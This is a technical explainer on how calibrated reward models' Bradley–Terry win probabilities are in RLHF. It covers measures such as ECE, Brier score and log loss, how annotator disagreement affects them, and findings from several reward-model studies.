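# Calibration of Reward Model Preference Probabilities

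## What is a reward model's win probability, and when is it calibrated?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. To train one, developers have people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and the reward model learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Developers then use its scores in place of human judgments to train a language model to write responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the part most concerned with style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

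Under the formula that most reward models use, the difference between two responses' scores predicts how often people will prefer one response to the other. Calibration is how closely these predictions match people's actual choices.

### From comparisons to a policy

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the method to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without access to a reward function. People watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and either chose the one they preferred, called the two equally good, or said they could not compare them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model. About 40 contractors produced the human data. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and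 nine responses, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single number for the whole response. Once the model has learned from the comparisons, it can score text that no person has read. The language model in training, known as the policy, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model is an imperfect proxy, a penalty grows as the policy's output drifts away from that of the model it started as. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a policy can otherwise start producing unfamiliar responses that score highly but are no better.

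### The Bradley–Terry formula

Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The reward margin is r(A) − r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparisons, turns that margin into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

σ is the logistic function, and its output is the win probability of A. Equal scores give 50%. As the margin grows, the win probability approaches 100% without reaching it. Christiano and colleagues compared the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

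| Reward margin | Win probability | Win probability after doubling every score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these numbers. Scores of 3 and 2 give a margin of 1, and so do scores of 103 and 102. The InstructGPT developers used this freedom to shift their scores so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Doubling every score keeps the responses in the same order but changes every forecast except an exact 50%, as the last column of the table shows.

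Training pushes the margins towards values that fit the recorded choices. For each pair the loss, which the training algorithm tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if 1 point below. Training with this loss is logistic regression on score differences.

This loss gives a reason to expect calibrated forecasts, in principle. Suppose that 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, and that each vote enters the training data separately. A margin of 1, which corresponds to a win probability of 73%, gives an average loss of 0.58. Raising the margin to 2 lowers the total loss on the 73 votes for A but raises it by more on the 27 votes for B, so the average rises to 0.67. The average loss is lowest when the win probability equals the share of votes for A.

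The training data may not contain that share. A hard label records only which response won, by a single vote or by a majority. A soft label is a number between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of annotators who chose A. Christiano and colleagues used a simple kind of soft label when they recorded a tie as one half for each clip. More recently, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) built soft labels from public datasets with several annotations per pair and compared them with majority-vote hard labels on the same data. The two kinds of label can differ a great deal. Hahami and colleagues point out that preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same hard label.

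### What calibration requires

Suppose a reward model gives the higher-scoring response a win probability of 73% in each of 100 pairs, and one person judges each pair. If the model is calibrated, about 73 of the 100 people will choose the higher-scoring response, though chance could easily make it 69 or 77. If only 60 do, the model is overconfident on these pairs, because its win probability is further from 50% than the share of people who chose that response, and if 85 do, it is underconfident.

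The 100 pairs in this test can differ from one another. People might agree 96% of the time on half of them and split evenly on the other half. The average is still 73%, so a model that assigned 73% to every pair would pass while being wrong about each one. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this pooling with weather forecasts. A forecast of 30% can match the overall frequency of rain across a mix of days on which it rains 20% of the time and days on which it rains 40% of the time. A stricter standard compares the model's probability with people's choices on each pair, which requires several votes per pair.

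The phrase "reward calibration" also has two other meanings. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for correcting the confidence that a policy states in its own answers. It can also mean removing biases from the scores, such as higher scores for longer responses, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limitation of Bradley–Terry reward models.

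### Whose agreement?

The correct forecast depends on how many people decide the label. Suppose 60% of a population prefer A in a given pair. One person drawn at random will choose A with probability 60%, but the majority of a randomly drawn panel of five will favour A about 68% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 about 98% of the time. A forecast of 60% is therefore right for the single annotator and badly underconfident for the large panel.

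*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues against measuring a text classifier's calibration against the majority label on questions that divide people. A classifier that reproduced the vote shares perfectly would always pick the majority label, but with probabilities well below 100%. The usual measures would count it as miscalibrated, and it could score better only by misreporting how divided people are.

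Some of the variation in votes on a pair would remain with only one annotator, because people don't always repeat their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about a user, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs a second time, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The scale included "about the same", so some mismatches may be changes to or from a tie rather than reversals, and ten people are too few to estimate the rate precisely. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes individual cases, including an annotator who scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and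 54 on another. These cases came from a deliberate search for inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how often such swings happen.

The most useful default target for a win probability is the chance that an annotator drawn at random from a population prefers one response to the other. This equals the fraction of the population who prefer that response, which is how Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) define the target in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. Vote shares estimate this fraction, the pair's agreement rate, and it fits the usual interpretation of the Bradley–Terry formula.

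Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out what that interpretation assumes. Every response has a fixed utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total, so the only randomness is in which annotator is drawn. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who choose A is exactly σ of the utility difference. A margin of 1 then means that 27% of annotators have a bias towards B large enough to outweigh A's higher utility. The scores are measured relative to the spread of these biases, so if the biases varied twice as widely, the same utility difference would correspond to half the margin.

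Halpern and colleagues' definition treats each annotator's preference as fixed, but the repeat judgments above suggest that people sometimes change their answers. An observed vote share therefore reflects both disagreement between people and inconsistency within each person, and one vote per annotator is not enough to separate the two. Christiano and colleagues made a rough allowance for error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which limits any win probability to 95%, however large the reward margin.

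One objection to treating vote shares as the target is that, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues, the proportion of judges who give an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. If each judge is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, a 70% majority among many judges can make it nearly certain that the majority is right. This matters for pairs in which one response contains, say, an arithmetic error. The agreement rate can still be the target, but a calibrated 70% only forecasts what people will choose, and they may choose the worse response.

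### Accuracy, disagreement and ignorance

Developers report a reward model's accuracy more often than its calibration. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response that people chose has the higher score, so it depends only on the sign of each margin. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but turns a forecast of 60% into one of 98%. Sun and colleagues argue that reward models therefore don't have to use the Bradley–Terry model, because picking out good responses requires only the right order. The size of the margins can still matter when a policy is trained against them. Thies and colleagues found that the calibration of reward models correlated strongly, but not perfectly, with their accuracy on a benchmark.

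Disagreement among annotators also limits accuracy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training set with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers outside it with 69.6%. The average agreement rate is not enough to determine how votes split on individual pairs. If every pair split people 84 to 16, agreement would average about 72.6%, and a perfect predictor would be right about 84% of the time on single votes. Agreement would be about the same if people were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, but the best possible accuracy would then be about 73%. A predicted win probability of 84% would match the split on every pair in the first case, but would be wrong for every pair in the second,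 where the preferred response's true probability is either 100% or 50%.

A win probability near one half can have two causes. One is disagreement among annotators. If half prefer A and half prefer B, 50% is the correct forecast, and more training data would not change that. The other is uncertainty in the model. The reward model may have seen too little similar text to rank the two responses, even though 95% of people would agree on which is better. A forecast of 50% is then poor for that pair, and more data would move it. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), on content moderation, makes the same distinction between irreducible uncertainty in the data (aleatoric) and reducible uncertainty in the model (epistemic).

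A single margin cannot show whether a reward model is uncertain because people disagree or because it lacks relevant data. Hahami and colleagues note that standard reward models, which give one score per response, provide no measure of their own uncertainty. A common remedy is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ, since models with enough relevant data should agree even where people do not. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried a version of this, training several predictors on different samples of the comparisons and asking people to judge the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. The researchers called the method a crude approximation, and it made performance worse on some tasks.

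## How is calibration measured when people disagree?

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs test pairs that the reward model did not see in training, the model's win probability for each pair, and at least one human vote on each pair. One vote per pair is enough for the usual measures, but the stricter pair-by-pair test needs more.

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 test pairs and one person votes on each. In each pair, the model gives the higher-scoring response a win probability of at least 50%. We sort the pairs into bins by this probability, then compare each bin's average probability with the share of votes that went to the higher-scoring response. The numbers below are invented to illustrate an overconfident model.

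| Win probability | Pairs | Average win probability | Share who chose the higher-scoring response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 300 | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| 60–70% | 250 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| 80–90% | 150 | 85% | 74% | 11 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 95% | 82% | 13 points |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share in each bin against the bin's average win probability. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Here they fall below it, and the gap widens as the win probability rises.

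The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pairs:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed share − average win probability|

For the table, this gives 0.3 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.15 × 11 + 0.1 × 13 = 6.4 percentage points, or 0.064. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so an underconfident model could have the same ECE. The diagram is therefore worth reporting too.

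The result also depends on the bins. In a wide bin, overconfidence on some pairs can cancel underconfidence on others. In a bin with few pairs, chance alone produces a gap. If a bin holds 25 pairs and the model's 75% prediction is exactly right, the observed share will still differ from 75% by about 7 points on average. With 2,500 pairs, the average difference is 0.7 points.

### Counting each pair in both orders

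Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. An evaluator who computes the win probability of the first response in every pair will therefore find that people preferred it 100% of the time, in every bin. For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives the higher-scoring response a 73% win probability in each of 100 pairs. The first response then has a win probability of 73% in 73 pairs and 27% in the other 27. Comparing these probabilities with the observed 100% gives an ECE of 0.39, when it should be 0.

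*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by entering every pair twice, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed. In the example, the bin at 73% then holds 73 wins and 27 losses, and the ECE is zero. The reliability diagram becomes symmetric about its centre, so an overconfident model's points lie below the diagonal to the right of 50% and above it to the left.

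Counting each pair once, from the predicted winner's side, as in the table above, keeps only the right-hand half of that diagram. This gives the same ECE if the bins on the two sides mirror each other and none straddles 50%. A bin centred on 50% contains both copies of each of its pairs, so its predicted and observed averages are both exactly 50%, whatever people chose. Ten equal bins between 0 and 1 avoid this problem, but with 15, the middle bin hides any error between about 47% and 53%. The swapped copies add no evidence, so error bars should be based on the 1,000 pairs, not the 2,000 entries.

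### Brier score and log loss

A model that gives 50% to every response is useless for choosing between them, but it has an ECE of zero on any dataset that lists each pair in both orders, because exactly half of the entries are wins. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models that score the steps of a mathematical solution, points out that binned measures can give good scores to models that collapse in this way. A model that returns the dataset average for every input puts everything in one bin, where its prediction matches the average outcome.

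Checking accuracy alongside ECE reveals when a model always predicts 50%, but some uninformative probabilities still score well on both. Suppose a reward model ranks the responses as people do in 70% of pairs, and gives every predicted winner a 70% probability. Its ECE is zero and its accuracy is respectable, yet it gives the same 70% to a pair that differs by an obvious arithmetic mistake and to a pair that differs in political slant.

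The Brier score and log loss assess each prediction separately, without bins. Let p be the win probability of response A, and let y be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B.

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log loss = average of −log(win probability of the chosen response)

Log loss is the Bradley–Terry training loss, computed on test pairs. Swapping A and B changes neither the Brier score nor the log loss, so each pair needs to appear only once. A model that always predicts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69 on every dataset.

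If a share q of the population prefers A, the expected Brier score for the pair is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when the win probability equals the agreement rate. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability achieves the best expected score. Log loss is also strictly proper. The second term comes from disagreement among people, and no prediction can reduce it. On a pair that splits people 70 to 30, even a perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Comparing Brier scores across datasets is misleading if annotators disagree more on one than on the other. Two models tested on the same votes have the same second term, so the difference between their scores reflects their predictions.

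A standard decomposition connects the Brier score to the reliability diagram. With each pair in both orders, and treating all predictions in a bin as equal to their average,

Brier score = 0.25 − resolution + calibration error

Resolution is the average squared distance of the observed shares from 50%, and calibration error is the average squared gap between the observed and predicted shares. For the data in the table, resolution is about 0.027 and calibration error is about 0.006, which gives a Brier score of 0.228. The overconfident model has a better Brier score than the one that always predicts 50%, even though its ECE is 0.064 and the other model's is zero.

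Log loss penalises extreme overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. If 90% of people prefer A, a forecast of 99% adds 0.008 to the lowest achievable Brier score and 0.14 to the lowest achievable log loss. Raising the forecast to 99.9% increases the Brier penalty only to 0.010, but the log loss penalty to 0.37. A few very confident errors can therefore dominate the average log loss.

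### What one vote per pair cannot reveal

Win probabilities can be right on average but wrong for every pair, like the pooled weather forecasts described earlier. Suppose a reward model gives every predicted winner a 75% chance, but people unanimously prefer that response in half of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. The predicted winners are preferred 75% of the time overall, as forecast, but the forecast for each pair is off by 25 points.

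With one vote per pair, this test set looks the same as one in which every pair splits people 75 to 25. In both, each vote has a 75% chance of favouring the predicted winner, and the model's predictions can't separate the pairs because they are all identical. Its expected Brier score is 0.1875 either way. Single votes can still show that another model is better, since one that gave 100% to the unanimous pairs and 50% to the divided ones would score 0.125. Without such a model for comparison, nobody could tell whether 0.1875 reflected a poor model or unavoidable disagreement.

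An evaluator can find some of the errors that an overall measurement hides by testing calibration within subsets, such as coding questions or requests for advice. If the pairs on which annotators agreed unanimously were mostly about code, the test would show that the model was underconfident on code and overconfident elsewhere. This only works when some visible feature, such as topic, separates the unanimous pairs from the ones that divide annotators.

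Researchers can distinguish the test sets by collecting a second vote on each pair. Two people will agree 62.5% of the time if every pair splits 75 to 25, and 75% of the time if half the pairs are unanimous and half are evenly split.

### Majority labels and individual votes

When a pair has several votes, many studies reduce them to a majority label and compute ECE against that. Baan and colleagues tested this approach on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An "oracle" that reproduced the vote shares exactly had an ECE of 0.25 against the majority label. An ordinary classifier scored better, at 0.14, although its probabilities were far from the vote shares. The sentences in ChaosNLI were chosen because they had divided earlier annotators, so majority labels would distort ECE less on typical data.

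Instead of ECE, Baan and colleagues propose comparing the prediction with the vote share on each item. For a preference pair, their main measure is the absolute difference between the win probability and the vote share. The same change can look quite different under the two approaches. When the researchers divided the classifier's outputs by a temperature, its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very large errors, but also fewer items where the prediction was almost exactly right.

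In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) accept the criticism of majority labels but keep ECE. They draw one annotator's vote at random for each item, compute ECE against those votes, and average the result over 100 draws. This measures how closely the model's confidence matches how often a randomly chosen person will agree with it. In an artificial example where one cluster of inputs had labels split 70 to 30, fitting a temperature to majority labels lowered ECE against the majority from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised ECE against individual votes from 6.26% to 9.64%.

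The same reversal appears in trained language classifiers. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared a model trained on majority labels with one trained on the vote shares from ChaosNLI. The majority-label model had the lower ECE when measured against majority labels (0.036 versus 0.098), while the vote-share model had the lower ECE when measured against vote shares (0.031 versus 0.090).

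Tao and colleagues' version of ECE corrects the target, but it still averages over all the examples in each bin. A constant forecast of 75% would pass it on the half-unanimous, half-divided test set. Partly for this reason, they also report Brier score and log loss, which both measure the distance from the full distribution of votes.

Some studies that aim to predict vote shares still measure calibration against majority labels. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to state the probability that people would prefer one response to another. They measured squared error against the share of ten votes, but computed ECE after converting each share to a winner and dropping ties. On one model, their best training method had a lower squared error than temperature scaling (0.076 versus 0.084) but a higher ECE (0.088 versus 0.083). The ranking of the two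 methods therefore depends on whether the evaluator keeps the vote shares.

### Testing individual pairs with a few votes

Vote shares are noisy when few people vote. If a share q of the population prefers A, and m randomly drawn people vote independently, the share of votes for A has variance q(1 − q)/m. With q = 0.6 and four votes, the standard deviation is about 0.24. The vote share can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and 18% of the time at least three of the four votes will go to the less popular response. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take 96 votes. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) notes that most language datasets have only three to five annotations per item.

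The noise inflates any measure of pair-level error. A reward model that correctly predicted 60% would still, with four votes, miss the observed share by a wide margin on most pairs. For squared error there is an exact correction. Write v for the vote share, and split the observed error into two parts:

p − v = (p − q) + (q − v)

Square both sides and average over possible draws of voters. The cross term vanishes because v equals q on average, which leaves

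average of (p − v)² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/m

The last term is the noise. It contains the unknown q, but the votes themselves provide an estimate. The average of v(1 − v) is q(1 − q)(m − 1)/m, slightly too small, so dividing v(1 − v) by m − 1 gives the right amount on average. The corrected error for a pair is

(p − v)² − v(1 − v)/(m − 1)

This requires at least two votes per pair. It can be negative for a single pair, so it is only meaningful as an average over many. For the flat forecast of 75%, it averages 0.0625, the square of the true 25-point error, if half of the pairs are unanimous and half are evenly split. If every pair's true split is 75 to 25, it averages zero.

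A few votes on many pairs can make this average precise. Suppose a model predicts a 60% preference on each of 1,000 pairs, every prediction is correct, and each pair has four votes. The corrected average will have a standard error of about 0.003. If the predictions were typically off by 10 percentage points, the average would rise by 0.01, so the test would probably detect the error. Identifying which pairs the model had wrong would take dozens of votes on each pair.

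Li and colleagues report squared error without this correction. With ten votes, noise adds at most 0.025 per pair, so up to a third of their best method's error of 0.076 could be noise. Their comparison between methods is still fair, because noise adds the same amount on average to every method's error.

The absolute difference that Baan and colleagues use has no equally simple correction, and it can give the best score to the wrong forecast when there are few votes. With one vote per pair and an agreement rate of 60%, the forecast with the smallest expected absolute error is 100%. They list being a proper score as one of the measure's advantages, but that holds only if the vote share is close to the true rate, as it is with their 100 votes.

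Sorting pairs by their observed votes can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose that in every pair, 75% of people prefer one response, and the model correctly predicts 75%. With four votes per pair, 32% of pairs will be unanimous for the predicted winner by chance, and the model will look underconfident on them. Another 21% will be tied, and the model will look overconfident on those. An evaluator can avoid this by sorting the pairs with some of the votes and testing the predictions against the rest.

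All these calculations assume that the voters are independent draws from the population of interest. They also count careless votes as disagreement. Baan and colleagues caution that one set of votes may mix subpopulations with quite different views. For example, a vote share of 50% could come from two groups that are each nearly unanimous but prefer opposite answers.

### Human votes and constructed answers

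Some test sets for reward models contain no votes on which response people prefer. In RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, the developers decided which response in each pair should win. One response may be working code and the other the same code with a bug. ECE on such a set measures the gap between the win probability the model gives its higher-scoring response and how often that response is the one the developers chose.

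Calibration to a benchmark's designated answers can differ a lot from calibration to annotators. Suppose one of two code responses has a bug, and 80% of annotators notice it and prefer the working code. A reward model that gives the working code 80% is calibrated to those annotators. If the benchmark designates the working code as the correct answer, the model is right every time on such pairs and looks 20 points underconfident. Another model might give its preferred response 95% on every pair and match the designated answer in 95% of them. Its ECE would be zero, but it would be overconfident about annotators if they chose that response only 75% of the time. *RewardUQ* computes its calibration results on RewardBench, so they measure calibration to designated answers, even though the paper defines calibration in terms of preference probabilities.

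Two datasets of human votes suit the question better. The human preference set of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. Each pair has one user's vote, so the dataset supports only group-level tests. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, which is enough for the corrected pair-level test as well. Votes from language models are a cheaper substitute for human votes. In Li and colleagues' main test, the ten votes per pair came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas, so a low error there shows agreement with a simulated population rather than with real people.

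### Pairwise and top-1 calibration

Thies and colleagues give formal definitions of calibration for models that predict rankings. Two of them apply to reward models, and both describe groups of cases rather than single cases. A model is pairwise calibrated (they write "sub-2") if, among all cases where it predicts with probability α that one item will rank above another, that item does rank higher in a fraction α of them. It is top-1 calibrated if the probabilities it gives for which item will come first in a larger set match the observed frequencies in the same way.

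Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose a reward model gives equal scores to three responses, A, B and C. A third of people rank them A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four orders. People then split 50 to 50 on every pair, as the model predicts. The model also implies that each response has a 33% chance of being someone's favourite, but A and C are each the favourite of 42% of people and B of only 17%. The example adapts one from Thies and colleagues, with the predictions and the true rankings swapped.

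Their experiment on reward models tests only top-1 calibration. It uses RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and one designated correct answer. They leave out a category that allows several correct answers. They sort the predicted probabilities of all four responses into ten bins and compare the probabilities in each bin with how often those responses are correct. A model that gave 25% to every response would have an ECE of zero here too.

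For scores on the Bradley–Terry scale, the chance that response i ranks first is

e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))

This assumes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. The paper's appendix gives the formula with raw scores in place of their exponentials, which makes the probabilities depend on the scores' arbitrary zero point. For example, a response that scores 3 against three rivals that each score 2 gets 33%, but adding 100 to all four scores lowers this to 25%. With exponentials, the probability is 48% in both cases. If the researchers used the formula as printed, their ECE values do not measure the calibration of the Bradley–Terry forecasts.

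## Are reward models calibrated on ordinary test pairs?

Reward models can be well calibrated, on average, to the annotators whose choices they learned from. The most direct evidence is from 2022. More recent studies mostly use benchmarks with designated answers, which provide less evidence about calibration to people's choices. One study that used public votes on whole chatbots found that several reward models greatly overrated one chatbot.

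### Crowdworkers' choices

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested reward models they had trained at Anthropic on conversations between crowdworkers and a chatbot. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two responses. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest one. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one.

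To test calibration, the researchers held out 35% of about 140,000 comparisons. They plotted how often the crowdworker had preferred the higher-scoring response at each reward margin, then compared the result with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident. The paper reports these results as curves, without an ECE, so they are hard to compare with later figures. One person judged each pair, so the test could detect only errors shared by many pairs with similar margins.

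The researchers dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker rated their preference at the weakest available level. This can push vote shares away from 50%. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, and 20 on each side choose the weakest level. Of the 60 votes that remain, 40 favour A. A model calibrated to those votes would give A a 67% probability of being preferred, although only 60% of the 100 people prefer it.

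Accuracy fell on pairs where both responses scored high. Bai and colleagues offer three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The last reason would lower the accuracy of even a perfectly calibrated model, since a response with a 55% win probability should lose 45% of the time. The researchers measured the model's accuracy on these pairs but not its calibration, so its win probabilities may still have been well calibrated. They trusted the calibration only for responses like those in the training data, with scores in the range they had tested.

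On a separate set of comparisons with designated answers, the largest model was confidently wrong on three comparisons. In each, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one sounded knowledgeable but was subtly wrong or misleading. In the worst case, it strongly preferred an inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections to a response that said it didn't know and suggested Google. The researchers had written that example, and they suggest the model erred because such text was too unlike the model-written responses in its training data.

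The reward model may also have been correctly predicting crowdworkers' preferences when it confidently disagreed with the designated answers. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts carefully, and found that they often preferred responses with broken links. On average, people matched the designated answers in this set only 75% of the time, compared with 86% for the reward model.

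A reward model calibrated to crowdworkers' choices may not be calibrated to other people's. On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, and it agreed with the crowdworkers even more often. Win probabilities calibrated to the crowdworkers' choices on these pairs would have been overconfident as predictions of the researchers' choices.

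*InfAlign* (2024) describes a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data as miscalibrated, but this doesn't contradict the 2022 result, because the paper uses the word for a different property. It scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and checked whether each response's score matched its rank among the 100. This test involves no human votes, and scores that pass it could be poor Bradley–Terry scores. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, two scores can differ by at most 1, so Bradley–Terry would give the best response at most a 73% chance of beating the worst.

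### Designated answers

Calibration attracted little attention for some time after 2022. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) remarked that very few works had explored it in reward models. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, made a much broader comparison, covering four ways to build a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small scoring networks on top of one language model;
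- an ensemble of eight versions of a language model, each with its own lightweight adjustments (LoRA adapters);
- a model that derives rewards from a fine-tuned policy's own probabilities, and repeats the calculation 20 times with random parts of the network switched off;
- a single linear scoring layer with a Bayesian estimate of the uncertainty in its weights.

Each method produces a central score and an uncertainty estimate, and the win probability comes from the central scores. The researchers trained on the preference datasets UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (about 77,000) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). They started from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that Skywork had already fine-tuned as reward models. They ran the LoRA ensemble and the random switching-off only on models with up to 4 billion parameters,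 because these methods need more computing power.

The researchers looked most closely at the 0.6-billion and 4-billion Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback. For these models, ECE on RewardBench was below 0.1 with all four methods, and it was typically below 0.1 in the wider set of experiments too. They computed ECE within each of RewardBench's four categories and then averaged the four values. This is stricter than pooling all the pairs, because overconfidence on safety prompts, for example, cannot cancel underconfidence on reasoning.

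However, these models had already passed a calibration screen. The researchers chose each method's settings using about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback, and ranked only candidates with an ECE of at most 0.05. The results therefore show how well calibration carried over from one dataset to another, and a developer who chose settings for accuracy alone might get worse calibration. UltraFeedback's labels also come from a language model. The two models examined most closely were thus trained and screened on AI judgments, then tested against designated answers, so their low ECE is not evidence of agreement with human votes.

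*RewardUQ* makes two remarks about model size that seem to conflict. It says that smaller models give more win probabilities near 50% but are slightly overconfident when they clearly favour one response. It also says that larger models are more overconfident, and offers this as the reason the overall ranking score improves less and less as models grow.

The two remarks concern different kinds of confidence. The first is about win probabilities, which reliability diagrams assess. The ranking score uses the uncertainty estimates. It treats a prediction as confident if the plausible ranges for the two responses' scores don't overlap, then rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors. A model could have wide ranges but extreme win probabilities, or the reverse.

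The ranking score can also penalise a better model more heavily, because it divides the rate of confident errors by a number that shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose a small model is 80% accurate and makes confident errors on 5% of pairs, while a large one is 90% accurate and makes them on 4%. With the weighting the researchers chose, the penalty is 0.139 for the small model and 0.143 for the large one. In their experiments, confident errors became rarer with size, but more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common. The second remark is therefore weak evidence that larger models' win probabilities are more overconfident.

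Thies and colleagues tested a wider range of existing reward models. They measured the top-1 calibration of every Bradley–Terry model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, using the benchmark's sets of four responses. Their chart gives the ECE of only the ten best-calibrated models, so it does not show how well calibrated a typical reward model is.

The four-response format also makes ECE smaller than the error on the model's top-scored response. Suppose a reward model assigns 90% to its top-scored response and 3.3% to each of the other three, but the top-scored response is correct only 70% of the time. Its probability is off by 20 points. The other responses are each correct 10% of the time on average, so their probabilities are off by about 7 points. Averaging over all four gives an ECE of 0.10. On pairs, the same overconfidence about the top-scored response would give an ECE of 0.20.

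The strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy may arise partly because calibration is itself measured against accuracy. Suppose two models both assign an average probability of 80% to the responses they rank higher. If one is right 60% of the time and the other 75%, the more accurate model's average probability is also closer to its accuracy. Still, the correlation suggests that developers who choose an accurate model from the leaderboard will often get a relatively well-calibrated one, at least with respect to the designated answers.

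The link was strongest for the benchmark's Focus category (which tests whether a reward model notices off-topic responses) and its Safety category. It was weakest for Math and Precise Instruction Following. Thies and colleagues suggest that responses can be more or less focused or safe, so a model's confidence can vary with their quality, whereas one small mistake can make a mathematical answer entirely wrong. They did not test this explanation. The correlations compare models with one another, so they don't show that reward models are better calibrated on safety prompts than on mathematics.

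All these results depend on how the researchers turned scores into probabilities. The printed formula without exponentials, described earlier, would also produce negative probabilities whenever some scores were negative and the total was positive. Reward models often give negative scores, so the researchers may well have used exponentials and left them out only in print.

*WildReward* (2026) reports an average calibration gap of less than 3 percentage points on pairs with designated winners. That figure was measured after fitting a curve that converts margins into probabilities, so it does not apply to the original Bradley–Terry probabilities.

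### Win rates between whole models

Human votes on chatbots can also test a reward model's calibration, even if nobody has voted on the particular responses it scores. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used the Elo ratings that Chatbot Arena computes from its users' votes. Differences between these ratings are like reward margins on another scale, with about 174 Elo points equal to a margin of 1.

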